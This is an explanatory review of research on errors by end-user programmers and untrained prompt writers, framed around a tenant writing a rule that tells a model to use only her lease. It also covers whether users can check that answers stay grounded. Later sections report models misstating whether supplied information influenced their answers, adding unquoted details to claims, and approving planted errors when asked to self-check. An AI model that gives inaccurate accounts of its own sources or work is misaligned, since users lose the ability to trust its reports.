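The tenant writes her instruction once, and the model is supposed to apply it to every question she asks. If she writes the wrong rule, even a model that follows it perfectly won't do what she wants. People without programming training were writing rules for computers long before chatbots, in spreadsheets, email filters and heating schedules, and researchers have studied their mistakes since the 1980s.

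### Programming as a means to an end

This activity is called end-user programming. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) defines it as programming mainly to get a result for personal use, whereas professionals write programs for other people. A teacher who builds a spreadsheet to track grades is an end-user programmer, and so is a software developer who writes a quick script for a private task. Ko and colleagues cite a projection that by 2012 over 55 million Americans would be using spreadsheets and databases at work, compared with under 3 million who programmed for a living.

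They define a program as any set of specifications that can take different inputs and that a device can carry out, so even a television recording schedule counts. The tenant's sentence seems to fit, since it has to work for questions she hasn't thought of yet.

People who program for themselves write programs only to get a result, such as grades or a recording. Ko and colleagues found that they rarely write down what the program should do, and often work it out only as they go. They also test little and tend to be overconfident that the program works. This can be reasonable, because planning takes attention, and for a small job it can take more than doing the work by hand. Similarly, a tenant with a dozen questions for a language model has little reason to spend an evening perfecting her instruction.

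### Small error rates that add up

Spreadsheets provide the most evidence. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combined 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. On average, 3.9% of cells were wrong. Professional programmers make errors at a similar rate, in 1.9–3.7% of lines of code in four large sets of industry data.

An error rate of 3.9% per cell matters because one wrong cell can spoil every result that depends on it. If each of N cells has an independent chance e of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)^N. When e is 3.9%, that chance is 63% for 25 cells and 98% for 100. The formula probably overstates the risk somewhat, because mistakes tend to cluster. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) describes a simple 25-cell task in which students got 2.2% of cells wrong. The formula implies that 43% of their spreadsheets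 would have an error, but 35% did.

Audits of spreadsheets in real use give very different error rates depending on what the auditors counted. Panko's 2000 review lists errors in 24% of 367 spreadsheets, but most of those spreadsheets came from a single British tax study that reported only errors large enough to change the tax due. Of the 54 spreadsheets audited from 1997 onwards, 91% had errors. The 2016 review lists errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets. These later figures probably overstate the error rate for household spreadsheets, since commercial firms did most of the audits and their clients presumably chose large or important files.

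A later study by Powell, Baker and Lawson found errors in only 0.9% of cells. Its inspectors spent about three hours on each spreadsheet, compared with about a week in the more intensive audits, so they may have missed more errors. But even at 0.9%, a chain of 100 cells would have a 60% chance of containing an error.

### What people leave out

Panko sorts the errors into three types, which are slips such as pointing to the wrong cell, mistakes in the logic of a formula, and omissions. In the 25-cell task, students had to prepare a bid for building a wall, and the instructions said that crews of two would work three eight-hour days. Omissions made up 53% of errors in one experiment with this task, and almost all of them left out the number of workers, days or hours. Panko blames the wording, which packed too many numbers into two sentences. In a different task, omissions made up 31% of errors.

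Omissions are also among the hardest errors to find, probably because nothing on the screen is wrong. The language models that Fox and colleagues used to check clinical notes were also weak at finding omissions.

People who look for errors of any type miss many of them. Across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, Panko found that people caught 60% of the errors on average. In one of these experiments, experienced spreadsheet developers checked a file with 14 planted errors. Fewer than 10% of the developers spotted each of the three hardest errors, and nobody found all 14.

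### Why people think their rules work

*Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2008) describes an experiment in which 35 students worked alone to build a two-year income statement for a small company. On average, they estimated an 18% chance that they had made an error, but 86% had made one. When one class heard this result, well over half of those who had worked alone still raised their hands to say that their spreadsheet was among the few correct ones.

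Part of the problem is that people don't work out how small risks add up. In a second experiment, students put the chance of an error in any one cell at 12.5% on average. Across the 25 cells of the wall task, that would make at least one error almost certain (96%). Yet before starting the task, they put the chance of getting it wrong at 34%, or 53% if they had read a warning about other students' errors.

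Building the spreadsheet also made them more confident. Across both tasks, their average estimate was 49% before they started and 38% afterwards. Panko suggests that people who catch a few of their own mistakes conclude that they are good at it.

Ko and colleagues report a related bias in studies where people judged whether spreadsheet values were correct. People accepted wrong values much more often than they rejected right ones, and between 5% and 23% of their judgements were wrong. Seeing a result immediately, with no sign of whether it was correct, made them more overconfident.

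Experience may help less than expected. On the wall task, 35% of undergraduates made errors, compared with 24% of business students who had built many spreadsheets at work. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 17 experienced students, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Panko concludes from wider research on human error that inexperienced people make at most about twice as many errors as experienced ones. Experienced people therefore make many of the mistakes in this section too.

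### If this, then that

Home-automation apps let people write rules such as "if I leave the house, then turn off the lights". Researchers call this trigger-action programming. Because these rules look like ordinary English, they are more like instructions to a language model than formulas are.

Untrained people can confuse events, which happen at a moment, with states, which last. Suppose someone writes "if it starts to rain and the window is open, close the window". The start of the rain is an event, and the open window is a state. If somebody opens the window ten minutes into the shower, the rule does nothing, because the rain has already started. *TAPping into mental models with blocks*, a study of people writing such rules in a visual editor, links this confusion to more complex behaviour.

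People can also forget to write a rule that reverses an action. Someone who writes "when I get home, turn on the heating" may expect it to go off when they leave, but no rule turns it off. Rules that look fine individually can also conflict. *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* (McCall, Zeng and colleagues) gives an example of two rules with the same trigger, one that locks a door and one that unlocks it. The owner may believe the door is locked when it isn't.

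People often don't notice the fault when they read a faulty rule. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) asked 153 people to predict what a series of ready-made rules would do. Half of the rules contained one of ten kinds of bug, involving the order of actions, timing or mistaken expectations. For most kinds, people's predictions were less accurate when the bug was present.

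But people do well with some rules. McCall and colleagues gave 447 people tasks that included writing policies for a smart home. In some scenarios more than 90% wrote a suitable policy, while in others nobody did. Participants didn't always object to patterns that checking tools flag as problems, so some of what researchers count as errors may be what the user wanted.

This range matters more for the tenant than the spreadsheet averages do, because her one-sentence instruction has to cover every question she might ask, and a cell usually does only one calculation. By the per-cell error rate she would almost certainly get the sentence right, but whether she does probably depends on how many of her questions are like the simple one she had in mind when she wrote it.

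### Four errors the tenant could make

None of these studies tested instructions about documents, so what follows is inference. It seems reasonable to expect four kinds of error from someone in the tenant's position:

- **An omitted case.** She tells the model what to do if the lease has the answer and what to do if it doesn't, but not what to do if the lease has half of it. The lease might say that she must pay for repairs "as listed in Schedule B", when she never uploaded Schedule B.
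- **An unclear boundary.** "Use only the lease" doesn't settle whether the model may add the deposit to the first month's rent, or explain a legal term that the lease uses without defining.
- **A hidden conflict between rules.** She saves an instruction to use only her documents and, months later, another to always mention relevant local law. Both make sense separately, but a question about notice triggers both.
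- **An untested belief that the rule works.** She asks about the deposit, gets the right figure and concludes that the model is keeping to the lease. She never asks about anything the lease leaves out.

Everyday words can also make a rule's boundaries unclear. Someone who asks for "the letters from March and April" wants letters from either month, but a program that took "and" literally would look for letters dated in both and find none. Suppose the tenant uploads her lease and a letter from the landlord, and writes "tell me if the lease and the letter don't give the answer". She might want a warning only when neither document gives the answer, or whenever at least one doesn't. If she asks about a cleaning fee that is in the letter but not in the lease, only the second reading produces a warning.

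How far these errors carry over depends partly on the machine. A spreadsheet carries out a formula exactly as written, while a language model can often respond to what a person meant. It will probably interpret the request for the March and April letters correctly, and it may point out that Schedule B is missing without being told to. This flexibility could make some badly written rules harmless, but it also makes mistakes harder to trace. If a formula gives the wrong total, the formula or its inputs must be wrong, whereas a wrong answer about the lease could come from the tenant's wording or from the model failing to follow it.

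The untested belief seems the most likely of the four to carry over, because it depends much more on how people judge their own work than on what kind of machine they are instructing. The omitted case is also likely to carry over, because people have to think of a missing clause before they can write a rule about it, no matter who or what will follow the rule.

### What reduced the errors

Some remedies make people more careful before they start. In Panko's second experiment, 28 students read how many people had previously made errors on each task, and 27 others didn't. Seven of the warned students (25%) got both spreadsheets right, compared with two of the others (7%). The difference is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test, and three quarters of the warned students still made an error.

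Working together had a larger effect. In the income-statement experiment, 27% of the 15 groups of three made an error, compared with 86% of the students who worked alone. Groups were also better at checking in a separate experiment, where teams of three found 83% of the errors in a spreadsheet and individuals found 63%. The gains were largest on the errors that were hardest to find.

Clearer wording and explanations help people understand home-automation rules. Zancanaro (2022) found some evidence that people were better at spotting wrong rules after reading how the system evaluates them. Using "when" for events and "while" for states also seemed to help people tell the two apart. With a system called AutoTap, people state what they want to be true of their home, and the system writes or repairs the rules. Novices made significantly fewer mistakes this way than when they wrote the rules themselves.

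Other tools let people see how a rule behaves before they rely on it. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) tested one that warns of possible problems and simulates a set of rules step by step. The tool helped people identify and understand problems that are hard to find on existing platforms, but the study was exploratory and had only 15 participants.

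The Whyline is a tool for people making 3D animations. When something unexpected happens, the user can choose a question, such as why a character didn't shrink, and the tool finds the answer in its record of what the program did. According to Ko and colleagues, it cut the time people spent finding faults by a factor of eight and let them complete 40% more tasks. With GoalDebug, a tool for spreadsheets, the user enters what a wrong cell should contain, and the tool proposes changes to the formulas. The right change was the first suggestion in 59% of cases and among the first five in 80%.

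Both tools help only after the user has noticed that something is wrong. Noticing is easy when a cartoon character stays the wrong size, but a tenant who reads "60 days" has no reason to ask why it isn't 30. The Whyline also draws on an exact record of the program's steps, but a language model's explanation of its own answer isn't such a record.

Researchers developed a method called "What You See Is What You Test" to help people who haven't noticed a fault. The user ticks each spreadsheet value that looks right, and colours show which parts of the calculation remain untested. A later version also lets the user cross out wrong values and shades the cells most likely to have caused them. Ko and colleagues report that, on larger spreadsheets, people who used this shading were better at finding faults than people without it. The shading depends on the user's judgements, however, and people often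 tick values that are wrong.

Several popular remedies for spreadsheet errors have much weaker support. In an unpublished comparison, Panko found almost no difference in error rates between spreadsheets that put all their inputs in one section, as experts often recommend, and those that didn't. In one test, error-finding software caught only 27% of planted errors. Checking whether the results seem reasonable is quick and worth doing, but Panko warns against stopping there because people are poor at spotting wrong numbers that way.

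Ko and colleagues describe examples as one of the main ways people learn what a programming tool can do. People often copy a working example and adapt it, which saves effort, but the copied rule was written for somebody else's purpose. If the tenant borrows a friend's instruction for summarising news articles, it may not cover a missing schedule or a conflict between two documents.

The results for groups suggest a simpler check than any of these tools. The tenant could show a friend her instruction and a few questions that the lease answers only partly or not at all, then ask what the friend would do in the model's place. If the friend hesitates or gives an answer she didn't want, she has found a gap in the rule before relying on it.

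## What do untrained people get wrong when they write prompts?

The four errors predicted for the tenant came from research on spreadsheets and home automation, but studies of people writing prompts have found similar ones. Those studies also found that people expect a model to understand an instruction as a person would, which they don't expect of a spreadsheet.

Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can’t Prompt*, asked ten people with little experience of writing prompts to improve a chatbot that guides a cook through a recipe. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. The researchers supplied a tool for testing changes systematically, but the participants mostly tried whatever came to mind. They also tended to assume that a change that worked once would always work, and that if a change failed once, the model couldn't do what they wanted.

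The tenant could misjudge her instruction in either direction. If a model wrongly answers 30% of the questions that her lease doesn't cover, there is still about a one-in-three chance that it will decline all three such questions she tries, and she might trust the instruction as a result. Or she might see one failure and drop an instruction that usually works.

The participants based their expectations on their experience of instructing other people. If the tenant told a friend to "use only the lease", the friend would probably know why she was asking, or would ask her. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning could also change how GPT-3 behaved, which wouldn't happen with a friend.

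Some of these habits persisted with later models. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, to look up a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Almost every student had a strategy for writing prompts, but the strategies conflicted. Some gave as much detail as possible because they thought this would produce a more detailed answer. Others kept prompts short because they thought the model missed details in long ones. They had learned mainly by trial and error, with some tips from friends and social media, and nobody mentioned using guidance from the companies that make the tools.

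The students often blamed their own wording when Copilot didn't return what they wanted. Panko's spreadsheet builders were overconfident, but self-blame can mislead people too. A tenant who assumes every bad answer is her fault may keep rewriting a clear rule that the model failed to follow. Many students also believed the same question would get the same answer on another day if the sources hadn't changed. But models usually generate text partly at random, so a rule that worked before can still fail.

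### Missing requirements

Much advice on prompts is about technique, such as giving the model a role or asking it to think step by step. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested whether teaching people to state their requirements helps more. A requirement is a condition the output must meet, such as starting with a short summary.

Thirty people with little or no background in language technology took a test before and after 40 minutes of training. In each test, they saw a working game, such as Connect Four, and sample conversations with a chatbot, such as a travel adviser. They had to write prompts that would reproduce both. For training, half practised listing the requirements of two other programs while a tutoring chatbot pointed out what they had missed or got wrong. The other half watched a video tutorial on prompting and practised with ChatGPT.

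Each person's score was the average of two percentages, the share of reference requirements that the prompt described correctly and the share of desired features that GPT-4o produced from it. The requirements group's score rose from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the tutorial group's started at 24.8% and rose only 0.7 points. Half of the score measured what the requirements group had practised, which probably helped them. But the output from their prompts also improved, by 12.7 points.

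Before training, people in the requirements group left out an average of 5.6 requirements each and got 0.5 wrong. After training, they left out 3.2 and got 0.7 wrong. Some requirements were missing because people hadn't tested the relevant case. Many never considered a drawn game of Connect Four, for instance, so they didn't ask for a message announcing a draw. A tenant who never thinks about what her lease leaves out could similarly forget the instruction to abstain.

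Prompts with better requirements tended to produce better output. The rank correlation between the two halves of the score was 0.71, where 1 means that both rank the prompts identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Leaving out requirements was linked to worse output (−0.49), but getting them wrong was not (0.05). Ma and colleagues conclude that models can correct a mistaken requirement but struggle to supply a missing one. This is plausible, but people wrote so few mistaken requirements that the study could easily have missed their effect.

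Beginners who ask models to write code have similar trouble. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, found that 120 beginning programmers struggled both to write prompts and to edit them. Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Substance Beats Style*, found that students' prompts fail more because they leave out information the model needs than because they lack technical vocabulary.

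The tenant's task is easier in one way, because she needs only a sentence or two rather than a long list of requirements. But nobody has shown her examples of the behaviour she wants, so she has to work out what it is herself.

### What models do when the prompt doesn't specify

Leaving out a requirement does no harm if the model meets it anyway. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The paper calls a prompt underspecified if it omits essential requirements, so that a model could comply with it in several inconsistent ways.

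In one study, researchers drew up 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They then wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements, and checked whether models also met the other half. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was 70.7% for formatting requirements but 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations.

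An abstention instruction is also conditional, so leaving it out would be risky. In Canedo's and Setiawan's tests, however, a grounding instruction alone was usually enough to make models decline.

How often a model met a requirement also varied more than twice as much between prompts when the prompt didn't state it. After a model update, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. One 2024 update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write text that was easy to skim. A model that had always told the tenant when a schedule was missing from her lease might stop doing so after an update she didn't know about.

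Stating every requirement causes a different problem, because models miss more of them when a prompt contains many. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt contained 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. The tenant can safely add a sentence or two, but a full page of rules might make the model miss some of them.

Yang and colleagues consider underspecification mainly a problem for developers, because ordinary users tend to need only one good answer from a prompt. A saved rule about documents is more like a developer's prompt, since it has to work for every later question.

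### How people revise their prompts

*Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise* (Desmond and Brachman, 2024) studied 57 prompt-editing sessions on a company's internal platform in 2023. The sessions contained 1,523 edits and typically lasted about 40 minutes. The most common type of edit changed the wording but kept roughly the same meaning. In 22% of edits, people made several changes at once, making it harder to tell which change had affected the output.

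Some prompts told the model what to do if it lacked the knowledge to answer, much as an abstention instruction does. People rarely edited these instructions, but 40% of the edits undid or repeated an earlier edit, compared with 8–9% of edits to the task, the context or the output format. Desmond and Brachman suggest that the edits may have had little effect or an unwanted one. An unwanted effect would fit Setiawan's finding that an abstention instruction can stop a model from giving many good answers.

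This is weak evidence, however. The logs don't show whether the models followed the instructions, and the researchers didn't know how experienced the users were. They also chose long sessions with many edits, which probably overrepresents people who were having difficulty.

Professional programmers don't necessarily test their instructions either. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and observed 14 of them using AI coding tools. Teams wrote files of standing instructions, which the tools load automatically, but rarely checked whether the files worked.

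Latif and colleagues also describe an earlier analysis of 238 such files. Over 99% departed from at least one recommended practice. The files averaged 10.5 departures each, and their writers rarely corrected the early ones. The analysis compared the files with published advice, not with what the tools did, so a departure doesn't prove that a file works badly. But these files have the same purpose as the tenant's saved rule, and people whose job includes testing software did not test them.

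### What "use only my documents" leaves open

None of these studies covered grounding rules, so the examples in this table are illustrations rather than findings. In them, the tenant has uploaded her lease, the building rules and her landlord's emails, and told the model to "use only my documents".

| What the rule leaves open | Documents and question | Strict answer | Looser answer |
|---|---|---|---|
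| Common knowledge | Rent is due on the 1st, or on the next working day if the 1st is a public holiday. Is it due on 1 January? | The documents don't list the public holidays. | No, because 1 January is a public holiday. |
| Arithmetic | The rent is $1,200 a month. How much is it for a year? | The documents give only a monthly figure. | $14,400. |
| Inference across files | The lease forbids anything that the building rules forbid, and those rules forbid satellite dishes. Does the lease allow one? | The lease doesn't mention satellite dishes. | No. |
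| Definitions | The lease forbids subletting but doesn't define it. Can my sister stay for a month without paying? | The documents don't define subletting. | Probably, because subletting normally involves rent. |
| Conflicting files | The lease makes rent due on the 1st, and a later email changes this to the 5th. When is it due? | The documents disagree. | The 5th, because the email is more recent. |
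| Partial answers | The landlord must repair the boiler, but the documents don't mention the windows. Who repairs the boiler and the windows? | The documents don't fully answer this. | The landlord repairs the boiler. The documents don't mention the windows. |

Few people would want the same column every time. Most would probably want the model to multiply the rent by 12, but many would want it to point out the conflicting dates. The tenant could make several of these choices by adding: "You may do arithmetic and combine clauses. Tell me if the documents conflict or answer only part of my question." This wording is untested, but it states what she wants.

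The correct answer can depend on what the user counts as being in the document. Suppose a tenant asks a model whether her lease lets her keep a cat, and tells it to say so if the answer isn't there. The lease doesn't mention pets, but one clause allows her to do anything in the flat that the lease doesn't forbid. The model should say that the lease doesn't mention pets if she wants answers only about subjects it mentions, but should say yes if she also wants answers that follow from its general clauses.

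A tester would have to choose between these readings too. One who required an explicit mention of pets would count "yes" as a missed abstention, while one who allowed inference would count "the lease doesn't mention pets" as over-abstention. Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context supports the second tester, since it allows combining facts, but the tenant can still choose a stricter standard.

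If she wanted an explicit mention and the model answers "yes", it may seem to have disobeyed her, but it followed a reasonable reading of her rule. This is a specification error, and she can correct it by rewriting the rule. If the model instead answers that the notice period is 60 days, the model is at fault, because the lease gives 30 days and no reasonable reading of "use only my documents" allows 60.

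### A missing experiment

A limited search found no study that measured how models respond to grounding or abstention rules written by untrained people. The closest is *Model Behavior Specification by Leveraging LLM Self-Playing and Self-Improving* (Park, Zamfirescu-Pereira and Kulkarni, 2025), in which 12 people wrote prompts for two chatbots. One chatbot gave feedback on poems and was not allowed to pay compliments. The other advised prospective graduate students and was not allowed to suggest contacting a particular professor.

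Each participant wrote one prompt with an ordinary interface and the other with a tool that simulated conversations, looked for messages that led the chatbot to break its rule, and rewrote the prompt to handle them. The researchers then scored each chatbot out of 100 on ten simulated conversations. With the ordinary interface, the median score was 77 for the student adviser and 44 for the poetry critic. With the tool, the medians were 96 and 93.

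Participants seem to have struggled most with thinking of enough situations to test. The median participant covered four topics for the student adviser with the ordinary interface and ten with the tool. Two people using the ordinary interface never got the adviser to break its rule, so they made only small changes to their prompts. Participants rated themselves about equally successful with both interfaces, despite the large difference in scores.

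These participants had experience writing prompts and came from departments related to computer science or AI, so untrained people might do worse. A grounding rule is also harder to check than a ban on compliments, because anyone can spot a compliment without opening a document. However, the chatbots ran on GPT-4, and newer models may follow prohibitions better.

A similar experiment on grounding would be straightforward. Researchers could ask untrained people to each write a rule for the same set of documents, then test every rule on the same questions, including some that the documents don't answer. They would also need to ask each person which answers they had wanted. This would distinguish cases where the rule didn't express what its writer wanted from cases where the model didn't follow the rule. Benchmarks can't make this distinction when researchers write both the rule and the marking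 scheme.

### Can stronger models work out what people mean?

Some evidence suggests that these problems will fade as models get better at inferring what people want. In Yang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, reliably met 44.7% of unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3 70B. Current models are far more capable than either, so they can probably infer more.

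A strong model may not have to choose between the two readings of the tenant's rule. It could tell her that her lease doesn't mention pets but has a clause allowing anything it doesn't forbid, which would give her what she needs under either reading.

But Ma and colleagues found that stated requirements were more useful with a stronger model. When they ran the same prompts on o3-mini instead of GPT-4o, the output improved, and the correlation between its quality and the quality of the requirements rose from 0.71 to 0.80. The benefit of requirements training also grew, from 19 to 23 points. Software that rewrites prompts automatically didn't make up for missing requirements. For example, one of the games crossed out the winning squares, and the software never added this requirement to the 51 prompts that left it out.

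A model can't always infer what people want from their words. A tenant preparing for a dispute may type "use only my documents" and want only what her lease explicitly states, while a neighbour planning a budget may type the same words and want the model to add up costs.

A model could ask the user to clarify a vague prompt. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) lists asking for clarification among models' common responses to underspecified requests, along with hedging and refusing. But Ma and colleagues point out that a model that always asks about vague instructions would quickly become tedious. A model with a strong default may also fail to detect that anything is missing.

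The evidence from 2026 is limited and indirect. The developers in Latif and colleagues' study still put considerable effort into planning and writing instructions for their tools. In Wilcox and colleagues' test, newer models responded very differently from one another when given the same option to abstain, so users can't assume that all models will interpret an instruction the same way. Neither study measured how well a model infers what an untrained person wants from a set of documents.

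Skill with phrasing will probably matter less as models improve. The tenant will still have to decide whether she wants calculations, inferences and partial answers, and tell the model if its usual behaviour isn't what she wants.

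## Can users tell whether the model stayed within their documents?

A model will sometimes break even a clear rule. If the tenant can spot the answers that break it, she can discard them and use the rest. But if one answer in twenty is ungrounded and she can't tell which, she has reason to doubt all twenty.

### Asking the model what it used

The quickest check is to ask the model whether its answer came from the lease. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models report this kind of thing accurately. They gave models a question and a piece of information that pointed to a particular answer. The models had to end their response with a line naming any supplied information their answer depended on, or "none".

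The researchers then removed the information and asked the same question four more times. This counterfactual test compares the model's answer with the one it would have given without the information. Suppose a user suggests "Lima" and the model answers "Lima". If the model gives that answer at most once in the four runs without the suggestion, the suggestion was influential. If it answers "Lima" at least three times, the suggestion made no difference. The researchers left out cases with exactly two such answers. An accurate model would name the suggestion in the first case and write "none" in the second.

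On 1,708 test questions, eleven frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 0.50 and 0.66 in balanced accuracy. This is the average of two rates: how often a model named a suggestion that was influential, and how often it didn't name one that wasn't. A model that guesses, or that always or never names the suggestion, scores 0.50.

Nine of the models named an influential suggestion only 1–31% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 named one in 10% of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 17%. GPT-5 mini named one in 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

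These frontier tests used suggestions from users, not documents, and a model may be more willing to say it relied on a lease than on a user's hunch. Zhou and colleagues tested passages only on small open models. Qwen3 8B scored 0.66, and its main fault was saying it had relied on passages that hadn't changed its answer. If larger models do the same with documents, they will tell the tenant "I relied on your lease" whether or not it is true. Training raised Qwen3 8B's score on passages to 0.77–0.84, but the tenant can't train the model she uses.

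Even an accurate statement from the model about whether a document changed its answer wouldn't show whether the answer is grounded. If a lease sets a 60-day notice period and the model would have said 60 days anyway, the answer is grounded even though the lease didn't change it. If the model misreads a clause and answers differently as a result, the lease changed the answer, but the answer is ungrounded.

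The tenant can run a rough version of the counterfactual test herself by asking the same question in a new chat without the lease. If she gets "60 days" both times, the model may have ignored her document, so that is the first answer to check against the lease.

Some people ask the chatbot to check its own answer, as a few participants did in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), but this can be falsely reassuring. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of facts taken from ten documents and had a model review it. The model approved nine of the ten wrong publication dates. It also missed 40 entries that the researchers had moved to the wrong place, and gave page numbers for them. Newer models would probably catch more errors, but a page number in a review doesn't prove that the model found anything on that page.

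### Asking for quotations

For long documents, Anthropic advises having the model extract word-for-word quotations first and then base its answer only on those. After writing a draft, the model can look for a quotation to support each claim and, where it finds none, replace the claim with empty brackets. Anthropic warns that these techniques, like the grounding instruction it also recommends, don't eliminate errors and that users should still check critical information. It gives no figures for how much each one helps.

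The tenant can check a quotation in seconds by searching her lease for the words. If they aren't there, the model has plainly failed, but its claim may go beyond the quoted words even when the quotation is accurate.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how often this happens. They gave fourteen models 222 questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Software checked whether each quotation was in the guideline. Another language model judged whether the quotations supported every point of the claim, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of two of the researchers. When a claim had an unsupported detail, this judge also searched for the missing evidence in the sections that the tested model had read. The table shows the results for five of the models.

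| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Claims fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy. The quotation supported the dose and the purpose but didn't mention the 12th week. Of the model's 401 claims whose quotations didn't fully support them, 347 similarly added a detail that wasn't in the quotation. Another 40 made a recommendation sound stronger than it was, 9 applied a recommendation to too many people, and 5 presented an association as a cause.

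Most of the evidence missing from Opus 5's quotations was in the guidelines, so its claims were usually better grounded than the quotations suggested. But a reader who sees only the claim and the quotation can't tell whether an unquoted detail came from the next paragraph or the model made it up. When Zhang and colleagues told the models that quotations must support every point of a claim, most models improved, but a gap remained. All the questions had answers in the guidelines, so these results are probably close to the best case.

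A short quotation can also hide an overstatement, a common fault in the newsroom answers. Suppose the model tells the tenant that either side can end the lease early, and quotes "on 30 days' written notice". Those words are in her lease, but the quotation omits the start of the clause, which gives the right only to the tenant. She would see this if she read the whole clause, so it makes sense to ask for complete sentences and to read the text around them.

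### Citations that don't support the claim

Many tools cite a page or a whole document instead of quoting it, which leaves the reader to find the evidence. Most measurements of these citations come from web research. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had models write research reports with links. For the eleven frontier models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. The checking software treated each citation as covering every uncited sentence before it in a passage, so it may have marked some sentences as unsupported when the citation was only for a later sentence.

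As the limit on searches and other tool use rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A report with a long list of sources therefore needs more checking than one with a short list.

A correct answer can also come with a citation that doesn't support it. In an analysis for the New York Times, the company Oumi tested the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy rose from 85% to 91% after Google changed the underlying model, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google disputed the method, and Oumi's checker was an AI model that could make mistakes.

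Part of the reason may be how models decide to cite. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) traced this decision inside Llama 3.1 8B and found that it depended heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same names appeared in the question and the passage. A passage can contain the right names and still not support the sentence that cites it. However, they studied one small model, and citations to a few uploaded files may be more accurate than citations to the web.

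### Whether people look

Users can catch errors through citations only if they read the sources, and few do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) studied the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. Only about 1% of visits to a page with an AI summary led to a click on a source cited in the summary.

This figure probably understates how often people would check a contract, because many of their searches don't matter much. But people also rarely checked when they had a reason to. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked on or hovered over fewer than a quarter of the references, and mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5.

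In a larger experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong by design. Most of them (189) never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People also spent about twice as long on a question when they opened sources, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1.

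People chose whether to click, so some of the difference may come from more careful people clicking more. Even though the sources were mostly accurate and relevant, people who opened them still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. Finding errors by inspection is hard in general. People checking spreadsheets, for example, missed about 40% of the errors.

Citations can reassure people who don't read them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that people trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

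Presenting citations better may help. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations that showed the steps behind a claim about data made people less likely to believe wrong claims and more likely to believe right ones. Showing the clause next to the answer might have a similar effect, because the tenant wouldn't have to open anything. None of these studies observed people checking answers about their own files.

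### A second model as checker

Software can do some of this reading. A claim checker splits an answer into separate claims and gives each one to a second model along with the source text. The second model judges whether the text supports the claim, often by giving a probability, and the software flags claims that score below a threshold.

In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a checker that combines three models. Two fast models check every claim, and a third usually checks it too unless both are confident that the source supports it. On 29,320 human-labelled claims from eleven collections, the checker had a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, level with the best single model on the public leaderboard. It caught 77% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 18% of supported ones. Used alone, each of the two fast models caught about two-thirds of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged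 about 11% of supported ones. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the checker, but they published its verdict on every claim so that others can check the score.

Whether this is good enough depends on the material. In RAGTruth, the largest collection, 1,269 of 16,371 claims from retrieval-augmented answers (7.8%) were unsupported. The published rates imply that the checker flagged about 3,430 claims, of which only a third were unsupported. But only 0.9% of the claims it passed were unsupported. Someone who relied only on those claims would therefore meet far fewer errors, but would have to discard or recheck many good claims.

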